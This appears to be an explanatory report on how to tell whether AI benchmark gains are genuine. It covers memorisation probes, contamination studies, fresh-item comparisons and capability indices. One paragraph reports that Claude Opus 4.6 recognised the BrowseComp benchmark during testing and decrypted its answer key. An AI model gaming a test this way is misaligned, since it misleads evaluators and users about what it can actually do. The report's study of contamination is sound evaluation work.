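A tester can also check whether the model can reproduce a test problem from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a model the first 60% of a problem and checks whether it can write the rest, or even the correct answer. This needs no access to the model's probabilities or training data. But a model may recall a problem under one prompt and not another, so a failure is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the problem. A success can also be a good guess. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a study in which models named the right files for SWE-bench items up to 76% of the time, but also did so up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark.

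OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified used many prompts for each item. It gave GPT-5 the item's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and had it question three other models over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply, and could even write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the item had appeared. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI published one example for each model:

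| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | ID and part of the description | The condition that the fix adds to Django's login code |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ID and a summary of the issue | The file and function, a comment word for word, and the four lines of code below it |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | ID only | Details of the description, the corrected rule for usernames, and the line numbers of the change |

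The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the prompt contained almost nothing to guess from. GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition exactly but put it too early, before the code that looks for the username under another label. Its version would have rejected some valid logins, so recalling a fix is not always enough to pass the test. Opus 4.5 recalled code that the fix deleted, which a model taking the test can read in the project anyway. This example shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised code from the project, but less clearly that it had memorised the fix.

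The probe doesn't measure how many points exposure added to any model's score. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the items each model remembered, and it had no unexposed copies of the models for comparison. It also left out reasoning models and acknowledges that the three models it tested differ in ability. The nearest thing to an estimate is the 31 faulty, nearly impossible items that GPT-5.2 solved, which are worth 6.2 points on a 500-item benchmark. The true effect could be smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, or larger, because memory may also have helped it on sound items.

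The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Another approach compares what models write during the test with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also appear in the original program. For Claude Fable 5, the share exceeded 75% on 13 of 186 tasks and reached 98% on one. *SWE Atlas* made a similar comparison for its own coding tasks and found no cluster of near-identical solutions. Like Anthropic's screening of SWE-bench, these comparisons can miss cases where a model remembers only a single name from the solution.

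### What familiarity is worth in points

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prior exposure on scores by disguising the SWE-bench Verified items. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without fixing the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program let the agent work with the new names while the original tests still applied.

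| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested that model only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of exposure.

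The disguise changes some comparisons between models. GPT-5.4-mini's 2.2-point lead over GPT-5.1 disappears, though a lead that small could be chance. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4-mini grows from 26 points to 31, so familiarity with the test doesn't explain that lead and may even have made it look smaller.

Strange names might also make any project harder to work on. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 items newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's pass rate stayed at 17.3%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test could have missed a real effect. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss on the newer items would be only 4 percentage points, roughly one standard error.

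A model can be familiar with a project without having seen the test. A programmer who knows Django well finds bugs in it faster, and a company that uses Django would want that. The drop of 6 to 11 points on the full benchmark probably reflects some of this useful knowledge as well as memorised fixes.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find answers it never memorised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of this. The search results may include pages about the benchmark, which they detect from the web addresses. A page may contain the question, which they detect from the longest stretch of text the two share. The page may also contain the answer, and they use a judge model to decide whether it does. These checks require a record of what the agent read, which companies don't always provide.

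On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, one agent found the answers to about a quarter of the questions and then answered about 95% of those correctly. As with the copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, such counts exaggerate the effect on the score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that finding benchmark pages inflated an agent's score by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where it found no such pages (20.8%), but the gap may exist because those questions were harder. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points to its overall score.

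OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that, while taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later improved its detection of leaked answers and corrected the model's published scores, but the best single-agent result fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, Anthropic reran 11 items with the leaks blocked, and the model still solved eight. Anthropic made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of 11 items when they were rerun. Cursor's experiment on SWE-Bench Pro, where blocking access lowered Opus 4.8's score by 14 points, shows that the effect can be much larger when the answers are easy to find.

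### Paraphrases and close variants

Spiesberger and colleagues call exposure to reworded test items "soft contamination". They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. To find these, they turned a sample of Olmo 3's training data into numerical representations of meaning, picked the passages closest to each test item, and had a judge model decide which were duplicates.

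They found duplicates for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best of the usual filters caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

These figures need careful interpretation because the definition of a duplicate is broad. Any tutorial on flattening a list counts as a duplicate of the MBPP item, though tutorials are a normal way to learn programming. The effect of duplicates on scores matters more. To measure it, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or reworded versions of half of each benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related control benchmark. The table shows the changes in points.

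| Benchmark and training | Half it trained on | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, reworded | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model also improved on items it had not trained on, but not on the control, a pattern the paper calls shallow generalisation. If this happens in real training, holding back half of a benchmark would not reveal the problem.

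However, the controls for MuSR and ZebraLogic are poor. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the MuSR control, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The ZebraLogic control consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. MBPP has the best control, another set of Python exercises called HumanEval, and the reworded items helped a lot there. So the evidence that such gains stay within one benchmark is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

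In a more realistic trial, the researchers mixed reworded duplicates of 125 MuSR test items into ordinary training data. They included four duplicates of each item per 10,000 examples, which was their estimate of the natural rate. All three models they tried scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than they did with clean data. But the estimate of the natural rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are unusually common online, and the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating 125 items at once also meant that MuSR problems made up 5% of the mixture. The trial shows that soft contamination can matter at plausible levels, but 10 points is not a good general estimate of its effect.

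### Training on the test task

A developer can also train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses without including any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much of the progress between older and newer models this explains. They compared 56 open models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices more often. Larger training runs give better models, so they fitted

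A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C the amount of computation used in training, c the point at which scores begin to rise, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and both gaps shrank to about half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also recreated the gaps by giving this training to only some of the older models.

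Changing the question format helps explain why. A benchmark can list the possible answers and have the model choose a letter, or it can check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Benchmark | Gap with listed options | Gap without them | Gap with listed options after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
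| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but their knowledge was not noticeably greater relative to the computation they had used. Memorisation of the test items is unlikely to explain the improvement, since there was almost no gap when the same questions were asked in the other format.

There was still progress, because the comparison is at equal computation and models with larger training runs scored higher even after the adjustment. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU result, because training on 600,000 worked problems may well teach a model some mathematics. In that case, the older models caught up by gaining a real ability that the newer ones already had.

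### Is it cheating?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would give every model equal preparation for the test task before comparing them. They don't regard training on the test task as malpractice, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes took it up.

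Spiesberger and colleagues consider the more radical defence that developers may aim to train models on every common task, so that little of what users ask is unfamiliar. Such a model could be very useful even if it generalised poorly. They accept this but reply that developers should then state that aim, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar problems too.

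Most users would probably accept training on tasks similar to a benchmark's when those tasks match their own work, as GPT-6 Astra's targeted training may do for some companies. The objection is stronger when the training only helps the model handle the test's format. Users rarely need a model to choose between four listed answers, so a 7-point gain on MMLU that disappears without the list is worth little to them. Training on the test items themselves can't be defended in the same way, because the score no longer measures how the model handles questions it hasn't seen.

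It is hard to give the models in current release tables equal preparation, because outsiders can't retrain most of them freely and older versions eventually go offline. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest an easier check. They would report the benchmark that improved alongside a second one from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance.

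## Does the gain hold on new questions of the same kind?

Researchers who find traces of exposure rarely learn how many points it added to the score. A more direct approach is to score both the old and the new model on the public items and on fresh items, then compare the two gains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises readers to look for this comparison on the model in question, because a leaderboard average or another model's result may not apply to it.

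Here is an invented example in which a public gain of 20 points shrinks to 5:

| | Public items | Fresh items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| New model | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Gain | 20 points | 5 points | |

The old model's drop doesn't show that it had seen the public items. The fresh items may simply be harder, which would lower both scores. If the new model had also dropped by 10 points, to 70%, its gain would still be 20 points and there would be nothing to explain. But it dropped by 25, and harder items alone are unlikely to account for the difference:

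excess drop = (80 − 55) − (60 − 50) = 15 points

Those 15 points probably come from something that affects mainly the new model, such as contamination or training aimed at the public items. With 500 public and 100 fresh items, their standard error is about 5.4 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so chance is unlikely to explain them. With only 50 fresh items, the standard error would be about 7.4 points and the result would be borderline.

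### Rebuilding a famous test

By 2019, image-recognition researchers had tuned their programs on the same test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that the later gains came partly from adapting to those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the ImageNet benchmark and the smaller CIFAR-10.

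Scores on the new tests were 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed and the gains held. AlexNet, an early network, scored 56.5% on the original ImageNet test and 44.0% on the new one. The top-ranked network scored 82.9% and 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the programs, each point gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

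The new images were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed only in how readily human annotators had matched the photographs to their labels, yet average scores ranged from 11.8 points below those on the original test to 2.1 points above. People who write new items for a language benchmark face the same problem, since small choices can change every score substantially.

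Harder items don't always leave the gain unchanged, however. Recht and colleagues offer a simple illustration in which each model has a skill and each item a difficulty. If the fresh items are harder but equally varied, every model's score moves by the same amount d on a scale based on the normal distribution:

Φ⁻¹(fresh score) = Φ⁻¹(public score) − d

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the invented example, the old model's fall from 60% to 50% gives a d of about 0.25. The new model should then fall from 80% to about 72%, a gain of 22 points over the old model, so the observed gain of 5 points is far below the prediction. If the fresh items were so hard that the old model scored only 10%, the formula would predict 24% for the new one, and the gain would shrink to 14 points without any contamination. It is therefore best to choose fresh items about as hard as the public ones.

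The ImageNet result is good evidence that later gains can still generalise after a test set has been reused for years. It is weaker evidence about memorised answers, because the ImageNet networks learned from a separate set of training images, while a language model may have been trained on the test itself.

### School mathematics, and what came later

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared language models' scores on the public benchmark GSM8K with their scores on a new set, GSM1k. Human annotators wrote GSM1k's 1,205 problems to match GSM8K.

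The researchers checked more carefully than most that their new problems, GSM1k, were about as hard as the GSM8K originals. Annotators shown five problems, only one of them new, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models too old to have seen GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. A large drop in a model's score on GSM1k is therefore unlikely to be due to harder problems.

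Scores fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Exposure to test questions can also make a gain look too small. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, so its lead over the smaller Mistral models should have been larger on the new problems than on the public ones. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept only its largest model's training data clean. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns the reasoning even if it has seen the test questions.

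Later comparisons have mostly found little sign of inflated scores on public items. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, has 615 public and 205 private items. Across 47 model configurations, the two sets gave nearly the same ability estimates (a correlation of about 0.97), and no model did systematically better on the public items. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models averaged 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 private ones. With so few public items, they may just be harder by chance.

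Both benchmarks were probably too new for their public items to have entered much training data, so the results are most useful as a baseline. If later models score much higher on the public items while their scores on the private items lag, training on the public items will be the first explanation to consider.

Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, compared the gains between nine pairs of older and newer models on two cohorts of game-development tasks. On average, the gains on the two cohorts differed by only 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −6.9 to +5.0, so a modest effect is still possible. Training experiments also provide encouraging evidence. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports gains on four benchmarks that came out after the researchers had collected their training data.

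### Dated items and training cut-offs

LiveCodeBench attaches a release date to each programming problem. A tester can then compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. A drop at the cut-off looks like evidence of contamination.

A lower score on newer questions is, by itself, weak evidence that a model memorised the older ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after each model's cut-off, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's knowledge gradually goes out of date, so it legitimately knows more about the months just after its cut-off than about later ones.

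Their remedy is to subtract the change in a control model that has no cut-off at that date:

inflation = (tested model before − after) − (control before − after)

This is the same calculation as in the invented example, but with dates instead of public and fresh items. On LiveCodeBench, it shows GPT-4o's advantage dropping by 9.0 points at its cut-off in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its cut-off in April 2024. Neither model shows a significant jump at the other dates tested, so exposure is the likely cause.

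The evidence for newer models is mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's performance on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, with forecasts that older GPT models had made before the outcomes were known. They found a jump at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cut-off, but only 60 of the questions fell before that date. GPT-5.4 and two other models showed no significant jump at their own cut-offs, though the test could have missed a small one. So if GPT-5.5 beats an older model on questions from before December 2025, a reader should check that the gain also appears on later ones.

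A steady score across dates doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated either. In *Test of Time* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline on LiveCodeBench after another model reworded the problems, even though the solutions were the same and the models had already been exposed to the older problems. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sharp drop on newer programming problems for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that alone doesn't rule out exposure to the older ones.

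### SWE-rebench, a test that keeps changing

A rolling benchmark avoids old items by replacing them regularly. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced one that collects recent repairs from GitHub, runs every model five times in the same harness, and flags results on tasks older than the model's release. The leaderboard for February 2026 uses 57 tasks from that month (SWE-rebench (2026)). It includes several pairs of successive releases:

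| Upgrade | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 60.0% | 60.7% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 64.4% | 62.8% | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.8% | 58.2% | +1.4 |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 58.7% | 62.8% | +4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.5 | 57.4% | 58.5% | +1.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 to M2.7 | 54.6% | 51.9% | −2.7 |

Fifty-seven tasks are far too few to tell whether these upgrades helped, though at first sight hardly any did. By the rule of thumb, the standard error of each gain is about 6.5 points for a single run, and five runs reduce only part of it. The leaderboard's own error figures are mostly below 2 points, but they evidently cover only the variation between runs. Detecting a true gain of 5 points 80% of the time would take around 750 tasks with one run each. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches, but even the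 110 new tasks for March to May 2026, reported in AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026), are too few to judge most upgrades.

Larger differences are easier to see. Aigazine gives MiniMax M2.5's score on the public SWE-bench Verified as 80.2%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8%. On SWE-rebench's 48 tasks for January, Opus 4.6 led by 51.7% to 39.6% (AI-Radar (2026)), and in February by 65.3% to 54.6%. Over the two months combined, Opus led by about 11 points, a little over two standard errors. The harness may explain part of the wider gap, since developers usually choose their own for public scores. Still, a buyer who relied on the Verified scores would have thought the two models nearly equal.

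Scores from different months can't be compared. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on SWE-rebench in January and 58.5% in February, although the model was the same. The February tasks may have been easier, but SWE-rebench had also dropped an 80-step limit and begun giving models the names of some functions that the tests call. K2.5 was 6 points behind Kimi K2 Thinking in January and 1 point ahead in February, but comparing K2 Thinking's January score of 43.8% with K2.5's February score would show a gain of almost 15 points.

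### Private items and Meta's own code

Private items can stay the same across releases, which keeps scores comparable, but they are hard to keep private. To test a commercial model, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to its developer's servers. They believed that developers don't usually train on such data, but kept back a few extra problems in case some did. The items must be sent again to test each new release. A developer who sees the scores can also use them to choose between versions of a model, even without seeing the items. If the private items closely resemble the public ones, practice on the public items may raise scores on both, as it did for MuSR in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues.

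A company can avoid most of this by drawing tasks from its own code. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does this automatically. An AI agent selects changes that Meta's programmers have already made, and the tested model must produce each change from its title and summary. GPT-5.5 then grades the result against the programmers' version. The system accepts a benchmark only if clearly stronger models beat weaker ones on it, and otherwise revises the choice of tasks.

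The researchers built five benchmarks this way, using Claude models to check the order. They then fixed the rules, drew new tasks and ran two OpenAI models that they had not used to build the benchmarks. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gain of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). Sixty of the tasks had also appeared in the sets used to build the benchmarks, and without them the gain is 5.1 points.

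This is good evidence that the upgrade helped on code that the models had almost certainly not seen. The size of the gain is less certain. GPT-5.5 was the grader as well as one of the models tested. In a related test, a Claude grader ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 did, but that doesn't rule out GPT-5.5 slightly favouring its own work here. The choice of tasks may also have enlarged the gain. For one group of programmers, the system replaced 81 of 96 tasks with larger changes because the first set didn't separate two Claude models well enough. The gain may be smaller on ordinary changes at Meta, many of which are small and easy.

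Some of the gain also came from GPT-5.5 finishing more often. It produced no output on 7% of the tasks, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4. On the tasks where both models produced a change, the gain was 3.9 points. The larger overall gain is a fair measure because users benefit when a model finishes, but the 3.9-point gain is closer to the difference in code quality.

### Problems without published answers

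A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 problems from theoretical physicists whose answers are unpublished. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 46.

Many of the problems change something in a published calculation. One takes a result about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the four-dimensional version. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found or remembered the right paper but got the wrong answer because they used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra adapted them correctly. The test therefore measures whether a model can adapt a published method, not just find or remember it, but it doesn't require a new idea.

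Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Some experts had used AI tools to prepare their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few solutions had leaked. Each agent had only one run, but Astra would be very unlikely to score 49 out of 50 if its true success rate were much below 90%. Chandra and colleagues didn't test Astra's predecessor on the same problems, so the study doesn't measure a gain.

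The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) reported that the models it tested scored below 40% on the 2025 problems. A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). The improvement is too large to dismiss, but its exact size means little because the problems, systems and rules for attempts all differed.

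The coding-agent company Cline (2026) ran several models on the 2026 olympiad problems and kept each model's best score on each problem over multiple attempts. It warns that six problems are too few for a stable estimate. A strong olympiad result may also be weaker evidence about a new release than it seems. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 performance of Google's Deep Think mostly realised potential already visible in earlier models. Testing the 2025 models on the 2026 problems under the same rules would properly measure the gain.

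Open research problems are a stronger test, because no human had the answer beforehand either. The main uncertainty is how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results that the company had chosen. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. The success rate would be 50% if the model had attempted 20 problems, but 1% if it had attempted 1,000.

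The First Proof challenge avoids this by fixing the list of problems in advance. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten problems whose solutions they hadn't published, and OpenAI ran a model on all ten (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). According to the headline of Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (2026), OpenAI solved five.

The approximate number of problems attempted is known for OpenAI's much larger release in October 2026. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made at least some progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project (November 2026) reports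 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

These results show that the model can do original mathematics, however the problems were selected. But the 9% rate depends on which problems OpenAI put on the list, and it counts partial progress as well as full solutions, so it doesn't predict how the model would do on a problem that a mathematician brings to it.

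The results are also indirect evidence of a gain over earlier models, since people could already have tried those models on many of the same problems, though we don't know how hard anyone tried. Running the model's successor on the roughly 3,600 problems where the model made no progress could test for a gain directly, as long as the old model gets another attempt too. Some of its failures were probably bad luck, so it would solve a few of those problems on a second run without having improved.

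## Does a gain on one benchmark carry over to other tasks?

New test items of the same kind can show whether a model has learned more than the answers to one test, but not whether a model that has become better at fixing Python bugs has also become better at tax law. Most scores in release tables rise together, which suggests that it probably has. But scores can rise together for two reasons, and only one of them would lead us to expect much improvement on a task that the developer never trained the model on.

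### One dimension in many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, examines how closely benchmark scores correlate across models. It applies principal component analysis to a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

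If all the benchmarks measured the same thing, the first component would capture all the variance. In the simple case where k benchmarks are on the same scale and every pair has the same correlation r,

share of the first component = r + (1 − r) / k

With 12 benchmarks, the share is 8% if r is 0 and 82% if r is 0.8.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component captures about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to do well on the others, even when they seem to have little in common. No model had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing ones from similar cases in the data. This may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

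Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided that problem by using only complete data. Zhu took 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where 96 model configurations (each one model at one effort setting) had scores on all 12 on July 6, 2026. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance. This share is higher than Epoch AI's, probably because one firm ran all the tests in the same way and because the 12 benchmarks cover a narrower range of tasks.

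Epoch AI also found a weaker second component. It was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would be expected to produce, so it may be partly noise. Its largest positive weights are on benchmarks of office work and computer use, and its negative weights are on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The essay calls this dimension "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding.

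### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures so much, it makes sense to give each model a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining benchmarks. It used 39 when Epoch AI wrote its essay and 41 by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models aren't all tested on the same benchmarks, so a plain average would overrate a model tested only on easy ones.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the solution, which comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

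expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the published scores, so it can use models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks to compare models tested on only one kind. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

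The same rise in the index can mean very different gains on particular benchmarks. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI puzzle test have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Index | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record index score of 174 in November 2026. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. By the formula, those 5 points correspond to about 4 percentage points on WeirdML (91% against 87%) and less than half a point on ARC-AGI, where both models should score above 99%. Epoch AI says the best score has risen by about 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so the lead equals about four months of progress at that rate.

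Small differences in the index are weak evidence of a difference in capability. Under an older version of the method, Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 and Opus 4.7 at 156.3, each with an interval more than 10 points wide. The current version also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

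The index measures only the abilities its benchmarks test. Each score has to lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out Elo ratings such as those from Arena. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can train a model for particular benchmarks and so give it a higher index than it deserves. Separate indices for mathematics and software engineering help to show whether a gain is uneven across fields. If a model's general index is 155 and its mathematics index is 160, it does mathematics as well as a typical model with a general index of 160.

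Zhu left out each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores. This is a good result for comparing models in general, but successive releases are often close together. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations per model, so the error in a predicted difference between two models would be about 0.67 standard deviations if their errors are independent. That could easily exceed the entire gain from a small upgrade.

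### One ability or many?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce these data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay for work on each.

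Some past gains in AI were confined to one task, while others carried over to many. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs on many language tasks. Reality may also lie between these two cases, with some abilities supporting many tasks and others requiring separate training.

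The difference matters most to someone with an unusual task. If a single ability is rising, a lawyer who works on fishing quotas can expect the next model to be better at that work. If developers are training many abilities separately, the lawyer may have to wait until a developer decides that fishing law is worth the expense. Even then, models could keep improving very broadly, as long as developers can afford the data and computing power for each new skill.

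### Why scores that rise together can't settle it

Suppose a developer has separate teams for law, mathematics and coding, and each team adds 10 points to its own benchmark with every release. The three scores would be perfectly correlated across releases, and one principal component would capture all the variance, even though no team's work raised the other teams' scores. A developer who improved one general ability could report the same scores. More releases or more benchmarks of familiar kinds would not distinguish the two cases.

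Much of the correlation comes from time. Zhu fitted a related three-factor model and found that a language model's score on the main factor was closely associated with its release date (R² of 0.505). That factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the share fell to 59.6%. The size of this 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7.

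A strong common factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same age, but this doesn't prove a single ability exists either. Some configurations are larger models or use more effort than others, and a rich developer can spend more on every skill at once.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that, on a leaderboard of open models, the best values of the first component rose clearly with the computing power used in training, while those of the second and third were almost flat. This result looks more favourable to the single-ability reading, but the paper warns that such data also reflect changes in training methods and in which benchmarks developers were aiming at.

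Lower scores on new benchmarks are just as ambiguous, because a harder test would lower scores even if earlier gains were completely general. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 52 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks of the same type, such as mathematics, usually rose and fell together, but often dropped when a harder benchmark was introduced. Deveci and Ataman take these drops as a sign that gains are often specific to individual benchmarks.

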